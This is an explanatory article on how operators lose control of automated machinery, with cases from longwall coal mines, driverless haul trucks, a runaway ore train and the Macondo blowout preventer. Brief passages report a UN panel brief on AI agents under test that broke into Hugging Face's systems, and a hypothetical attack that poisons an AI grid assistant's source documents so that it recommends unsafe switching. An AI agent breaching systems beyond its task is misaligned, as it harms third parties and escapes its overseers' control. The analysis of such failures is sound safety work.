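# Loss of human control over automated infrastructure: oil wells, coal mines, spacecraft and the part AI plays

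## What it means to control a machine, and to lose control of it

Automatic control is the use of devices to keep a machine or process doing what people want, without a person moving every valve and switch by hand. Oil wells, coal mines, waterworks, power stations, aircraft and spacecraft all depend on it. In each, a device or program called a *controller* reads sensors and decides from second to second what the machine does next. The person responsible for the machine, called an *operator*, supervises it and can give it commands. Loss of control is roughly the state in which that supervision no longer has any useful effect. Most documented cases come from ordinary software, worn parts, wiring faults and poor procedures. A few recent cases involve artificial intelligence (AI), as does much of the worry about future ones.

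Many of these machines count as critical infrastructure. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how AI changes the security of such infrastructure, defines it as physical and organisational systems whose disruption would significantly affect public safety, economic stability, national security or essential services. Its examples are energy, water, transport, communications, healthcare and finance. According to the survey, these systems tolerate little failure, contain a lot of old equipment and depend heavily on one another. A regional gas pipeline clearly meets this definition, but a single coal mine or Mars probe probably does not, even though its failure can kill people or destroy years of work. Switching off critical infrastructure also disrupts it, so anyone designing a stop button has to consider the harm that using it can cause.

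### A pump and a tank

Suppose a pump fills a town's water tank. A sensor measures the water level and sends the reading to a controller, which switches the pump off when the tank is 80 per cent full and on again when it drops to 40 per cent. The pump and its motor are the *actuator*, the part that acts on the physical world. The reading changes what the controller does, the controller changes what the pump does, and the pump changes the next reading. Engineers call this a control loop. A human operator chooses the two limits and steps in when something looks wrong, but is not part of the loop.

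In a real waterworks the controller would probably be a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged industrial computer that reads its inputs, runs a fixed program and sets its outputs many times a second. It checks whether a reading is plausible only if a programmer wrote such a check. Without one, if the level sensor sticks at 60 per cent, the PLC will keep the pump running, as its program requires, while water pours over the rim.

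The operator may be forty kilometres away, at the screens of a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system, a network through which a few people watch and command many controllers from a distance. Such a system typically collects readings from each site every few seconds, so the screen shows the last tank level received, which may differ from the current one. Clicking the stop button on the screen stops the motor only indirectly, by changing a value in the PLC's memory. The PLC's program reads that value on its next cycle and switches off the motor if its other rules permit. The screen, the network, the radio link, the PLC and the motor's power switch together form the *command path*, which is everything an operator's command must pass through before an actuator moves.

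An emergency stop button on the pump house wall has a far shorter path, since pressing it cuts the motor's power at once, but someone has to be there to press it.

Finally, a careful designer adds a *safety system* with its own level switch near the top of the tank, its own logic and its own means of cutting the power. Its only task is to bring the process to a *safe state*, in which it can be left alone without harm. Here that means the pump is off. The safety system is separate from the normal controls so that one fault cannot disable both. Engineers grade it by the chance that it fails when needed.

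### What a stop command needs

An operator's stop command works only if five conditions hold, one after another.

1. The operator knows that a stop is needed. A stuck sensor defeats this condition, and so does an alarm buried among two hundred others.
2. The command reaches the controller. A dead radio link or a crashed server ends matters here.
3. The controller accepts it. Many PLCs ignore remote commands while a technician has switched the site to local operation, and a PLC whose program has hung accepts nothing until someone or something restarts it.
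4. The actuators carry it out. The contacts of a motor's power switch can weld together, and then the pump runs on although the PLC's output is off.
5. The stop takes effect before the harm.

The last condition depends on the total of several delays, and the tank example shows how little time they can leave to spare. If an alarm sounds when the tank is 90 per cent full, the pump will fill the remaining 1,200 litres of space in 60 seconds. The alarm may take 5 seconds to appear on the screen, and the operator needs perhaps 30 seconds to notice it, understand it and decide what to do. The command may wait another 5 seconds to be sent over the network, the PLC needs a fraction of a second to process it, and the pump takes 5 seconds to run down. The total is about 45 seconds, so the tank does not overflow. If a telephone call delays the operator by another 20 seconds, the total rises to about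 65 seconds and the tank overflows, even though the command was correct and every component worked as its maker intended.

The safety system exists for that operator. If the switch is set to trip at 98 per cent, it acts 48 seconds after the alarm, and the pump has stopped by the 53rd second. A lower setting would trip earlier, but it would often stop the pump before the operator had a chance to, and a system that trips too readily tempts people to bypass it.

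Each of the following sections covers a break in this chain or the engineering meant to prevent one. A single break makes the command fail unless there is another path to the actuator.

### Loss of control and its neighbours

*Loss of control* is a state in which operators cannot direct, limit or stop a system in time to prevent harm. "Cannot" matters because an operator who could have stopped the pump but chose not to had control throughout. So does "in time", for the reason shown in the tank example. The definition applies whatever the cause, whether a broken wire, an intruder or a misbehaving AI system.

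*Loss of view* is a state in which operators cannot see what a system is doing, or are shown something false. Loss of view and loss of control often occur together, but either can occur alone. If the operator's screen freezes while the PLC goes on filling and stopping correctly, the operator has lost view but the town still has water. If the screen shows the water level rising past 95 per cent and no command gets through, the operator can see the problem but cannot correct it.

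Loss of view can keep operators from controlling a machine even when their controls work, because they don't know what state it is in. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a lamp in the control room showed that the control system had signalled a relief valve to close, but the valve had stuck open. The operators could have stopped the leak by closing a second valve in the same line, but more than two hours passed before anyone did.

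Some accidents happen without any loss of control. When a lorry hits a tank or a contractor drills through the wrong pipe, the harm comes from outside the control system, and the operator can still command everything that the system commands.

An *interlock* is a built-in rule that blocks or forces an action whatever the operator commands. To the operator, it can look just like a fault. Suppose the operator orders a pump to start, but the PLC keeps it off because the pipe that feeds it is empty and running dry would wreck the pump. The command has failed at the third condition, but nobody has lost control in the sense defined here, because people chose that rule in advance and it is preventing harm.

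The same rule can cause harm when circumstances change. If the building is on fire and the pump feeds the sprinklers, protecting the pump is the wrong priority. Designers of fire pumps often leave out such protections because a ruined pump costs less than a burnt building.

### Where the definitions disagree

Other writers define control in substantively different ways. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) give the broadest account in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*. They complain that writers on the subject seldom define control before discussing its loss. They define being in control as being able to choose realistic goals that would not come about by themselves, and then to reach them reliably. Under this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it would happen anyway.

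They list four requirements. Whoever is in control must be able to set and change goals. There must be a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. The system must have enough capacity to deal with whatever disturbs it, which they call requisite variety, a term from cybernetics. And the goals of its parts must agree well enough with those of the whole.

The third requirement separates their account most sharply from one built on commands. If a water main bursts and drains the tank at 50 litres a second while the pump adds 20, the town runs dry even though the pump starts, stops and reports correctly. An engineer would say that the operator still controls the pump but has a serious leak. For Chin and colleagues, the waterworks has lost control because it can no longer achieve its goal. They also hold that control is a matter of degree and that one must always specify who has it and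 at what level. The operator may have lost control of the tank while the water company still controls the town's supply, because it can send out tankers.

This broad definition suits their purpose, which includes governments, markets and courts overwhelmed by AI-generated evidence. They concede that physical notions of control may work very well for something like a nuclear power plant. The narrower definition is easier to test for wells, mines and spacecraft, because an investigator can usually establish whether a command went out and what the machine then did. It is harder to tell from a log whether an organisation could "reliably achieve its goals".

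A second set of definitions concerns AI alone. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a body of forty experts established by the UN General Assembly, published its *Preliminary Report* in July. The report warns that the risk of losing control of AI agents, systems that plan and carry out actions through software tools, grows as people grant them more agency, but it does not define loss of control in that discussion. Its discussion of security groups loss of control with bias, deception and flattery of users, as a risk that arises when AI behaviour diverges from human goals.

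The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) defines loss of control as a situation in which humans "cannot reliably direct, constrain or ...". The release accompanied the panel's first thematic brief, published in September, on an incident in which AI agents being tested at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

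Apart from its last four words, that could describe a pump. It sets no time limit and does not mention harm. The brief, as quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, also distinguishes two kinds of failure. In the first, a system errs because it lacks knowledge or misreads a request, and greater competence tends to fix the problem. In the second, a capable system's actions work together towards a goal that its users do not share, and greater competence can make matters worse. A PLC with a stuck sensor is a failure of the first kind, as are most industrial accidents.

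In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, a report from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) describe loss of control as a hypothetical state in which an AI system has strayed so far from its authorised constraints that the operator can no longer prevent, constrain or revert unwanted outcomes. Including "revert" is useful because some harms can be undone, though an overflow of crude oil mostly cannot. They see precedents in aviation, nuclear power and medical devices, where complex systems behaved in ways that exceeded their operators' ability to intervene. By their summary, a 2025 US Senate bill uses a much broader definition, under which an AI system that behaves contrary to human instruction or operates beyond its intended scope is a loss-of-control scenario. That definition seems to include a system that disobeys once and that a person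 switches off a second later, which is better described as a malfunction under control.

In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) reject the framing of the panel's brief. They argue that it treats the Hugging Face breach mainly as a failure of the model, when the failure lay in corporate oversight and in the environment where the company ran its agents. Much of this criticism is compatible with defining loss of control as a state, whatever its cause. If a water company leaves a broken level switch unrepaired for a year, the operator on the night of the overflow cannot stop it in time, though the managers could have prevented it by having the switch repaired earlier. It is then true both that the operator lost control and that the company is to blame.

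ATT&CK for ICS, a catalogue of attacks on industrial control systems maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, treats loss of control as something an adversary causes. The entry covers a sustained loss, or a runaway condition, in which operators cannot issue commands even after the interference has ended. A temporary lockout is listed separately as denial of control. The catalogue divides loss of view in a similar way, with one entry for a lasting loss that forces someone to go out and restart the equipment or run it by hand, and another for false readings. These distinctions help people plan a recovery, but they leave out cases without an attacker, which include most of the mine, well and spacecraft failures.

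### Three hard cases

The definitions lead to different answers in cases where intuition is also uncertain. The answers below depend on how each definition's wording is interpreted, and one or two could be reversed under another interpretation.

| Definition | A plant shuts down when nobody wanted it to | A machine obeys a mistaken command | A machine obeys too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators cannot direct, limit or stop a system in time to prevent harm | Only if the shutdown does harm and they cannot reverse it in time | No, if they can still correct it | Yes |
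| Chin and colleagues | Yes for output, no for the safety of the plant | Yes, if such mistakes keep defeating the goal | Yes |
| UN panel's brief (autonomous AI only) | Yes, if people cannot reliably direct the system | No | Unclear |
| MITRE's catalogue (attacks only) | No, unless operators also lose the ability to command | No | No, though it may be denial of control |

Unwanted shutdowns are common and usually minor. For example, a vibration sensor fails, and the safety system stops the plant because it cannot distinguish a dead sensor from a shaking turbine. If the plant is safe when stopped, the owner loses production, but the operators lose very little control because they can find the faulty sensor and restart. Some systems, however, have no safe state. An aircraft is in danger if its engines shut down in flight, as is a hospital if it loses power. In such systems, an unwanted stop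 that nobody can reverse in time is a loss of control, so designers are wrong to treat "off" as always safe.

A mistaken command can be as simple as an operator typing 98 instead of 89. The machine carries out the command, and control is intact as long as someone can notice and correct the figure. Thapa and colleagues describe a more troubling hypothetical case on an electricity grid. An intruder tampers with the documents an AI assistant bases its advice on. The assistant recommends a plausible but unsafe switching action, and an operator who is short of time and tired of alarms approves it. The researchers class this as a weakening of human control, even though a person gave the order and the grid carried it out. The first condition in the chain has failed because the operator has a false picture and therefore does not know that a stop is needed. This is loss of view from the start, and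 it becomes loss of control if nobody can discover the deception before the damage occurs.

Definitions of control most often overlook the case in which a machine obeys too late. Chin and colleagues do cover it, counting badly timed action and too little time to react among the ways control fails. The panel's word "reliably" might cover it too, but a stop that always takes ten minutes to work is reliable in the everyday sense and useless to someone caught in a conveyor belt. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI came closer to the problem in its July report, which observed that human oversight of AI agents is not yet a measurable requirement with concrete expectations for intervention and reversibility. A time limit on how long an intervention takes to work would be an obvious requirement to measure.

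Sometimes operators accept the delay in advance. A radio signal takes between about 3 and 22 minutes to travel from Earth to Mars, and a lander's descent through the atmosphere lasts roughly seven, so a command to correct an error during the descent would nearly always arrive after the landing or the crash. Chin and colleagues report an objection to talk of AI loss of control, which is that people cannot lose control they never had. The objection is partly right about the lander, because its operators have no less control at the moment of entry than they had a minute earlier. But they are still in the state that the definition describes, and they knew before launch that they would be.

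## Coal-mine machinery that moved without orders or missed a stop command

Coal mines provide some of the best-documented cases of *uncommanded movement*, machine action that no operator ordered or expected at that moment. Most come from longwall mines, where miners work within arm's reach of heavy, computer-controlled hydraulic equipment. The computers ran fixed programs, and none of the longwall cases below involved AI.

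### Inside a longwall

A longwall is a coal face typically about 300 metres wide. A machine called a shearer travels back and forth along the face and cuts coal, which falls onto a conveyor. A row of 150 to 200 steel roof supports, called shields, stands beside the conveyor. Hydraulic legs press each shield's canopy against the roof. After the shearer passes, each shield in turn lowers its canopy, moves forward, presses against the roof again and pushes the conveyor towards the new face. The roof behind the shields collapses, as the mine's engineers intend.

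Miners originally worked every shield by hand. By the late 1980s most American longwalls had switched to automatic control, according to *System Safety Applications in Mining* (Dransite, 2000). Dransite was an electrical engineer at the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), the federal regulator. In the most complex arrangement, the shearer sends its position to controllers on the shields, and the shields advance in sequence behind it.

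Automation took many miners away from cutting heads, noise and dust. Along with the longwall method, it helped double the coal that American underground mines produced per worker-hour between 1986 and 1997. But people still have to run the shearer and watch over the shields, and they walk beneath the canopies for protection from the roof. Dransite describes them as essentially working inside a very large machine. If a canopy drops or a shield slides forward while a miner is standing on it, the movement can crush him or pin him against the conveyor.

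### The 1991 inspections

In 1990 a shield at an American mine advanced unexpectedly and pinned a miner, who survived. Miners elsewhere were reporting shield movements that seemed random, which they called "ghosting". MSHA inspected 57 longwall installations in February and March 1991 and found that 20 had had unintended shield movements. Dransite's *"Ghosting" of Electro-Hydraulic Longwall Shield Advance Systems* (1992) assigns one cause to each of the 20.

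| Cause | Mines | Share of the 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Sticking or defective solenoid valves | 6 | 30% |
| Moisture in a shield's control unit | 6 | 30% |
| Unknown | 3 | 15% |
| Poor training or wrong operation | 2 | 10% |
| Software and programming | 2 | 10% |
| Short circuit on a circuit board | 1 | 5% |

The table counts mines rather than incidents because many mines had several incidents with the same cause. Dransite took the repetition as a sign that maintenance staff had been slow to find the fault.

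An electrically operated valve, called a solenoid valve, lets hydraulic fluid into the cylinders that move a shield. If it sticks open, the shield can keep moving after the controller has switched the valve off. This fault is the hydraulic equivalent of the welded contacts that kept the pump running in the tank example, and it can happen on equipment with no computer.

The inspectors also noted whether each movement followed a valid command somewhere in the system. At 14 mines it did, and the movement was repeatable. At the other six, the movement was erratic and there was moisture in the control units.

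Dransite then moved eight older cases into a new category of start-up problems that the mines had since corrected, which cut the share for moisture from 30 to 10 per cent. This was fair for four of the eight, which were moisture cases more than a year old, because the manufacturers had since improved their seals. But three had no known cause, and at one of those mines the recorded remedy was to run the shields in manual mode, which may well have ended the movements without explaining them.

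Dransite also suspected that some early software faults were among the cases inspectors had classed as "unknown". Both identified software cases came from the most recent year, when only eight mines had incidents. The numbers are too small to show a trend, but software's share is probably higher than 10 per cent.

### How a shield came to move

In the 1990 accident, moisture had collected inside a shield's control unit, although the seals on its enclosure showed no obvious damage. The unit's keypad let miners select a neighbouring shield and order it to move. Current leaked through the damp parts of the keypad circuit and produced the same signals as pressed keys. The software had no check that could reliably tell the difference, so the unit sent the next shield forward, and it pinned the miner against a piece of conveyor tray. The shield stopped only when someone shut off the hydraulic pumps.

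The fix was to give the control units better seals and a program that continuously tested the keypad. A shield then moved only if the unit registered a shield selection followed by a movement key within a set time. The unit treated a movement key that was active before or during the selection as a fault. Damp can easily imitate one pressed key, but it is much less likely to imitate two in the right order within the set time.

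At another mine, if hydraulic oil stopped flowing after someone had programmed a shield to move, the shield stayed where it was and lost its connection to the computer. When the miners restarted the system, the computer carried out the old command. The command had been valid when given, but by the restart a person could have been standing on the shield.

The second software case also involved a leftover command. Shields lowered and advanced, apparently without a manual or automatic order. Investigators found that a function entered by hand was still active when the master control centre began its automatic override. Dransite's two papers differ slightly on who or what was at fault. The first says only that the function had not been removed before the override began, while the second says the software failed to remove it. The difference affects whether it makes sense to retrain the miners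 or change the program, and the mine changed the program.

After a quiet couple of years, ghosting returned in 1994. At one mine a shield unexpectedly lowered and injured a foreman, and miners complained that other shields were moving by themselves. Of the mine's 186 shields, 24 had defective position sensors, which were supposed to signal that a shield had finished its advance. When no signal came, the program tried the advance four more times and then lowered the canopy so that the moving conveyor could drag the shield into place, even if the shield had advanced correctly the first time.

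About one sensor in eight was not working, so retries built up and the controller fell minutes behind. A miner could watch the shearer pass, see a shield settle into its new position and step onto it, and the shield could then move again when a queued retry ran. The operators caused more unexpected movement by manually ordering the conveyor forward while it was under automatic control, because the automatic advance then followed.

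Dransite writes that the system was working exactly as its programmers had designed it to. The retries helped when bad ground kept a shield from advancing, but nobody had designed them for a face with 24 failed sensors. The mine repaired the sensors and trained its operators, and a software change cut the retries from four to two but kept the last step of the sequence. In another accident before the end of 1999, a defective sensor triggered the same lower-and-drag routine, and the canopy injured a shearer operator's head and neck.

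### An emergency stop that did not always work

According to Dransite's 1992 paper, MSHA required longwalls to have a hard-wired emergency stop, independent of the system's electronics and software. He advised miners to use this emergency stop and "not the stop button on the shield control unit", which sent its command through the same electronics that might be causing the trouble.

Dransite's later paper, however, lists a system emergency stop that sometimes failed among the incidents up to 1999. Someone had changed the firmware, the program stored in the controller, so that it drove the valves with rapid pulses instead of a steady signal. A pulsed signal is off for part of every cycle, even while the valve stays open. The change created a 100-microsecond window in which the controller would not carry out an emergency stop if it found the valve signal off. Dransite doesn't explain why, but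 the program may have treated an "off" signal as proof that the valve was already closed.

Such a fault is hard to find by testing. If, for illustration, the signal repeated every 1,000 microseconds and the controller checked it once per button press, each press would have a one in ten chance of failing. A technician who tested the button five times would have a 59 per cent chance of seeing it work every time.

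It is unclear how a firmware fault could defeat a hard-wired stop. Dransite doesn't explain it, and neither does *Addressing the Safety of Programmable Electronic Mining Systems*, in which Sammarco, who was an engineer at the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), repeats the case. Dransite writes that the controller failed to execute a command, which suggests that the stop depended on software. Perhaps the fault affected only a secondary stop function, like the button on the control unit, and the hard-wired stop still worked. Or perhaps the mine's main emergency stop ran through the controller despite the requirement. That would be much more serious, because the miners would have had no independent stop.

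A later American policy, MSHA's *Emergency Stop Switches and Microprocessor Based Control Circuits* (2007), requires a switch at each operator station that works independently of any microprocessor and overrides it. The stated purpose is to give the operator final control if the processor malfunctions or its program contains an error. But the policy fits a hydraulic shield poorly, because it covers self-propelled machines with electric motors and defines an emergency stop as a device that quickly cuts power to the motors that propel the machine.

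An emergency stop helps only if someone can press it. The 1991 inspection reports gave no indication that anyone had used the emergency stop in any of the incidents. In a later accident in New South Wales, an automatically advancing shield crushed a miner who was operating the shearer by remote control. Colleagues found him semi-conscious with his legs and feet under the next shield, where he could not readily reach an emergency stop. International Coal News reported the accident before investigators had established its cause.

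### Whether "ghosting" is the wrong word

Dransite disliked the miners' word because he thought it made the movements sound mysterious and unpredictable, and suggested that computers were the root of the problem. The inspectors had found mostly ordinary causes, such as worn valves, wet electronics and untrained operators, whose effects an engineer could predict.

MSHA asked NIOSH for help in 1995 because software seemed to be the main cause of accidents in which mining machines moved without a command or failed to stop. When NIOSH researchers analysed the data, they attributed few of the mishaps to software errors. Solenoid valves were the leading factor in both the United States and New South Wales. Sammarco concluded that people had blamed software because they knew little about it and felt uneasy with it.

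But such counts depend on where an investigator stops looking for causes. The 1994 accident is counted as a maintenance failure, which is correct but incomplete. The shield moved because the control program responded to the missing signal from a dead position sensor by trying again and then lowering the canopy. The program did what its specification required, but the specification was unsuited to a face with so many dead sensors.

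Sammarco (1999), in *Safety framework for programmable electronics in mining*, analysed 21 mine accidents and traced 38.1 per cent of the causes to the safety specification, which states what a system must do to keep people safe. No other stage in the equipment's life accounted for more. Twelve of the accidents involved hoists in Ontario, so the figure is only a rough guide to longwalls. Still, an earlier British study of 34 accidents in general industry put the share at 44.1 per cent.

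Whether a movement is predictable also depends on who is trying to predict it. An engineer with the program listing and a list of the dead sensors could have predicted the shield's movements at the 1994 mine. The foreman had neither, so for him the shield moved without warning. His position counts under the previous section's definition of loss of control, because he had to stop the machine in time or get out of its way. The term "ghosting" explains the cause poorly, but it describes what the miners experienced fairly accurately.

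### How often it happens

From 1995 to 2001, by Sammarco's count, the United States recorded 11 incidents involving programmable mining equipment, four of them fatal. New South Wales recorded 71 in its underground coal mines. Most of the incidents in both places were unexpected movements or start-ups.

The two totals can't be compared directly. New South Wales documented every incident, while American mines did not report near misses and did not have to report accidents in which nobody lost working time. The Australian figure is therefore probably closer to how often such equipment malfunctions. The American figures overstate the share of malfunctions that kill someone, because they leave out many harmless ones.

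These accidents are only part of the danger on a longwall. MSHA's *Longwall Accidents*, a safety alert, counts 545 accidents from all causes between January 2013 and March 2023, with seven deaths and 333 serious injuries. The miners were doing routine tasks such as shovelling coal, moving equipment or working on shields, and the alert does not count unexpected shield movements separately. A more recent death could easily be misclassified. MSHA's *July 1, 2026 Fatality* (2026) reports that a shield collapsed hydraulically on a miner who was doing maintenance on it. The notice advises mines to block shields against movement before such work and does not mention automatic control, so it gives no grounds for counting the death as ghosting.

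### Driverless trucks

Surface mines have since introduced driverless haul trucks, and one near miss closely resembles the stored command of 1991. WorkSafe Western Australia's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 286*, dated 24 May 2021, describes the failure of a trailer that provided wireless coverage. Two driverless trucks stopped because other vehicles nearby had dropped off the network and the control system was keeping a protective zone around those vehicles. The trucks were still connected, but everyone assumed they had lost communication, and the mine sent two operators to recover them by hand.

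While the operators were walking up to board the trucks, a colleague deactivated the last of the disconnected vehicles. This removed its protective zone, which was the only thing keeping the trucks stopped. The trucks resumed their last command, sounded their horns twice and drove forward. One operator got into a cab and took control, and the other moved aside as the second truck drove past.

The trucks had been in exception mode, a temporary halt that ends when its cause does. They needed to be suspended before the operators could approach safely. The operators did not notice the indicator lights showing the mode, and a waiting truck looks much like one that is off. Earlier communication faults may also have made them used to finding stopped trucks. WorkSafe Western Australia also lists the equipment's failure to detect a person about to board.

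Other accidents with automated mine vehicles had simpler causes, and in some the machine followed its orders faithfully:

- A control room operator directed a driverless truck to turn at an intersection that existed in the control system, but that nobody had marked on the ground. The truck collided with a water cart whose driver did not know its route, according to WorkSafe Western Australia's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226*.
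- After heavy rain in March 2019, two driverless trucks lost traction and collided at BHP's Jimblebar iron ore mine, as Mining.com's *BHP blames heavy rains autonomous trucks crash* reported. BHP told the regulator that the weather had come on too suddenly for it to apply speed restrictions to the driverless fleet, according to the trade magazine Fully Loaded.
- In May 2019 a semi-autonomous bulldozer ran into an excavator at the Wilpinjong coal mine in New South Wales and trapped its driver, who was unhurt. The measures that followed, listed in International Coal News' *Wilpinjong introduces measures after semi-autonomous equipment collision*, included a stop system on all machinery and on portable units for staff in the area, which would help with the problem of reach.

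The public record for 2025 and 2026 seems to consist mainly of brief notices without a full investigation. In a typical entry from September 2025, the Government of British Columbia's *Weekly incident report* (2025) describes an empty driverless truck that veered off course on a wet road and stopped in the opposite lane. A slippery road could also make a truck with a driver veer, and it is unclear from the entry whether the control system contributed.

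### The brakes that released after an hour

On the shields and in the truck incident, old movement commands stayed in force too long. *Runaway and derailment of loaded ore train M02712* (2022), a report by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), describes a stop command that expired too soon on a loaded iron ore train in Western Australia in November 2018. The train was nearly 2.9 kilometres long and weighed about 42,500 tonnes.

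On a conventional train, a pipe full of compressed air runs through all the wagons, and letting the air out applies the brakes. BHP, which owned the train, had added a second system that could apply the brakes while the pipe stayed full, by sending electronic signals along a cable to a control device on each wagon. At 3.38 a.m., on a downhill stretch, a connector in that cable came apart. The devices detected the loss and braked automatically, and the train stopped about two minutes later.

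The devices behind the break were now running on batteries. An industry standard specified that such a device should shut down to save battery power after an hour without power or signals from the locomotive. Control of the brakes would then return to the air pipe, and because the pipe was still full, the brakes would release.

The driver could have prevented this by moving a brake handle to its emergency position, which empties the pipe. The procedure called for that step, but BHP had not made clear to its drivers why it mattered. The driver left the cab without doing it and began applying handbrakes in the dark, one wagon at a time. A crew sent to help started on an empty train nearby by mistake. At 4.38 the brakes released on most of the wagons, and the train soon rolled away with nobody aboard.

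A separate protection system on the locomotive detected the movement and requested braking, and did so again when the train passed a red signal and when it was going too fast. The requests went to the electronic brakes, which had lost contact with most of the train, and the protection system could not empty the air pipe itself. The train reached 162 km/h and covered about 91 kilometres. Controllers at a distant control centre could now control the train only through the track, so they set a crossover to derail it. The derailment destroyed 245 wagons and two locomotives but hurt nobody.

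The investigators confirm that the wagon devices released their brakes as designed. A time limit would have been sensible for the old shield command, because an order to move becomes more dangerous as circumstances change. But a time limit makes a brake on a slope more dangerous, and it is safer for the brake to hold until a person releases it or another brake has taken over.

BHP had had a warning in March 2017, when a driver on the same line stopped after a similar fault and also left the air pipe full, though that train did not run away. The company's tests the next day showed that the brakes released once the devices' batteries began to fail, and the supplier confirmed the 60-minute limit. BHP changed its instructions to drivers within ten days. It did not add the fault to its assessment of runaway risks or check how well the new instruction worked, so the protection still depended largely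 on a driver's memory.

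## Commands that never took effect: subsea wells and spacecraft

Operators cannot walk to a valve on the deep seabed or to a satellite, so they depend entirely on the links and computers that the designers gave them. The driver of the runaway ore train could at least walk along it and apply handbrakes before it began to roll. In one of the five cases below, an explosion cut the link to the equipment. In the other four, a computer stopped working properly or carried out an order at the wrong time. Only the Remote Agent experiment of 1999 involved AI, and its fault was an ordinary programming mistake.

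### How a blowout preventer closes

In April 2010, Transocean's floating rig Deepwater Horizon was drilling Macondo, a BP oil well in about 1,500 metres of water in the Gulf of Mexico. Rock deep under the seabed holds oil and gas at high pressure, and drilling crews keep them out of the well with cement and a column of heavy fluid called mud. If both barriers fail, the crew can still close the blowout preventer, a tower of valves on top of the well. Macondo's was 17 metres tall and weighed about 400 tons. A wide pipe called the riser connected it to the rig, and the drill pipe ran down through the riser and the blowout preventer.

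Seven parts of the preventer could close around or across the drill pipe. Two were annular preventers, thick rubber rings that squeeze inwards until they grip the pipe. The other five were pairs of steel rams that slide in from opposite sides. Most of the seven could close only the gap around the pipe, and one pair of rams could cut thick pipe but not seal the well. Only the *blind shear ram* could both cut the drill pipe and seal the well, so every emergency function depended on it.

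To close any of these parts, a crew member pressed a button on a control panel. The signal travelled down an armoured cable to two control pods on the preventer, one blue and one yellow. Either pod could open a solenoid valve, the kind that stuck on longwall shields, and let pressurised fluid push the part shut. The National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council's *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012) describes five ways the blind shear ram could be closed.

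| Way of closing the blind shear ram | What starts it | What happened at Macondo |
|---|---|---|
| Direct command | A crew member presses a button on the rig | The crew used the panel to close other seals |
| Emergency disconnect | A crew member presses a button, which also releases the rig from the well | The command had no effect |
| Automatic mode function, or "deadman" | The pods lose power, signals and hydraulic pressure from the rig | Investigators disagree |
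| Autoshear | The upper part of the preventer breaks away from the lower part | The ram did not close fully |
| Underwater robot | A pilot on a ship steers a robot to the preventer | A robot set off the autoshear two days later |

The first two ways needed a working connection to the rig, but the deadman was meant to work after that connection was lost. Each pod contained two small computers that checked for three conditions: no power or signals from the rig, no communication with the other pod, and no hydraulic pressure from the rig. When all three held, the computers were supposed to close the ram using batteries and fluid stored in pressurised bottles on the preventer. Requiring all three presumably kept a single broken cable from triggering the ram and cutting the drill pipe during normal work.

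The crew could not tell whether a command had worked. The blowout preventer confirmed that it had received a signal, but it had no sensors to show whether a ram had moved, the pipe had been cut or the flow had stopped. This partial loss of view was built into the equipment.

### The orders of 20 April 2010

That evening the crew was preparing to leave the well so that another installation could produce oil from it later. BP and Transocean staff had misread a pressure test and believed that the cement at the bottom had sealed the well. Oil and gas began to flow in while they were replacing the heavy mud with seawater. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2014) used a computer simulation to estimate that the inflow began at about 8.51 p.m. The driller looked into an odd pressure reading at 9.31, and the crew first tried to close the preventer at about 9.43.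 For about 52 minutes, the crew could have sent the command to close it, but nobody knew that the well was flowing.

The crew's first command reached the upper annular preventer, which closed but leaked, probably because the flow had eroded its rubber. The rubber may already have been in poor condition, since the crew had pulled about 48 pipe joints through it while the preventer was closed during an earlier problem on the well. Their second command, at about 9.47, closed one or two of the pipe rams and stopped the flow. But gas above the preventer was already rising through the riser, and it exploded on the rig about two minutes later.

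No one gave the disconnect command until after the explosions. Between 9.52 and 9.56 p.m. a crew member pressed the button on the bridge, but the preventer did not respond. The command failed near the start of its path, probably because the explosions had immediately destroyed the cables. The fire soon broke the hydraulic line as well.

The judge in the civil case over the disaster found that the captain had not given the command earlier because he did not believe he had the authority. Transocean's rules put another manager in charge during drilling and the captain in charge during an emergency, but according to one letter to the captain, well control operations did not count as an emergency. He wanted the manager's permission even when the rig was on fire. The judge thought a properly trained captain would have disconnected by 9.48. The gas in the riser would still have exploded, but the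 well would have stopped feeding the fire.

### Whether the deadman worked

The explosions created all three conditions for triggering the deadman, yet the well kept flowing. Investigators agree on both points but disagree about whether the blind shear ram moved that night.

Both pods had faults. BOEMRE, then the federal offshore regulator, said in its *Report Regarding the Causes of the April 20, 2010 Macondo Well Blowout* (2011) that the 27-volt battery powering the blue pod's valves was too weak to open the critical one. It also said the crew had no way to monitor the pods' power supply, although suitable equipment existed. The judge blamed maintenance. Nobody had changed the battery since November 2007, although both the manufacturer and Transocean called for a new one after about a year.

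The U.S. Chemical Safety Board offers another explanation for the flat battery. Several wires in the blue pod were missing, broken or in the wrong place, and the board believes they falsely indicated that power and signals from the rig had failed. The pod would then have switched to its battery and drained it while waiting for the hydraulic pressure to drop, the remaining condition for triggering the deadman. Under either explanation, the blue pod could not have closed the ram.

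The yellow pod is harder to judge. Its valve for the blind shear ram had two coils so that either could open it if the other failed, but someone had connected one coil backwards. When both carried current, their magnetic fields cancelled out and the valve stayed shut. The judge concluded that neither pod had closed the ram on 20 April. By this account, the ram first moved at 7.48 a.m. on 22 April, when an underwater robot cut a plunger on the outside of the preventer to set off the autoshear.

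The board thinks a second fault in the yellow pod cancelled out the first. A separate computer, with its own 9-volt battery, controlled each coil. If one of those batteries was flat, only one coil received current, and with no opposing force from the other, the valve opened. The yellow pod completed the deadman sequence in all three tests after the accident. In the first test the ram moved only after a delay, which the board attributes to a battery that died partway through. The board then reproduced the effect with a similar valve that it had deliberately miswired.

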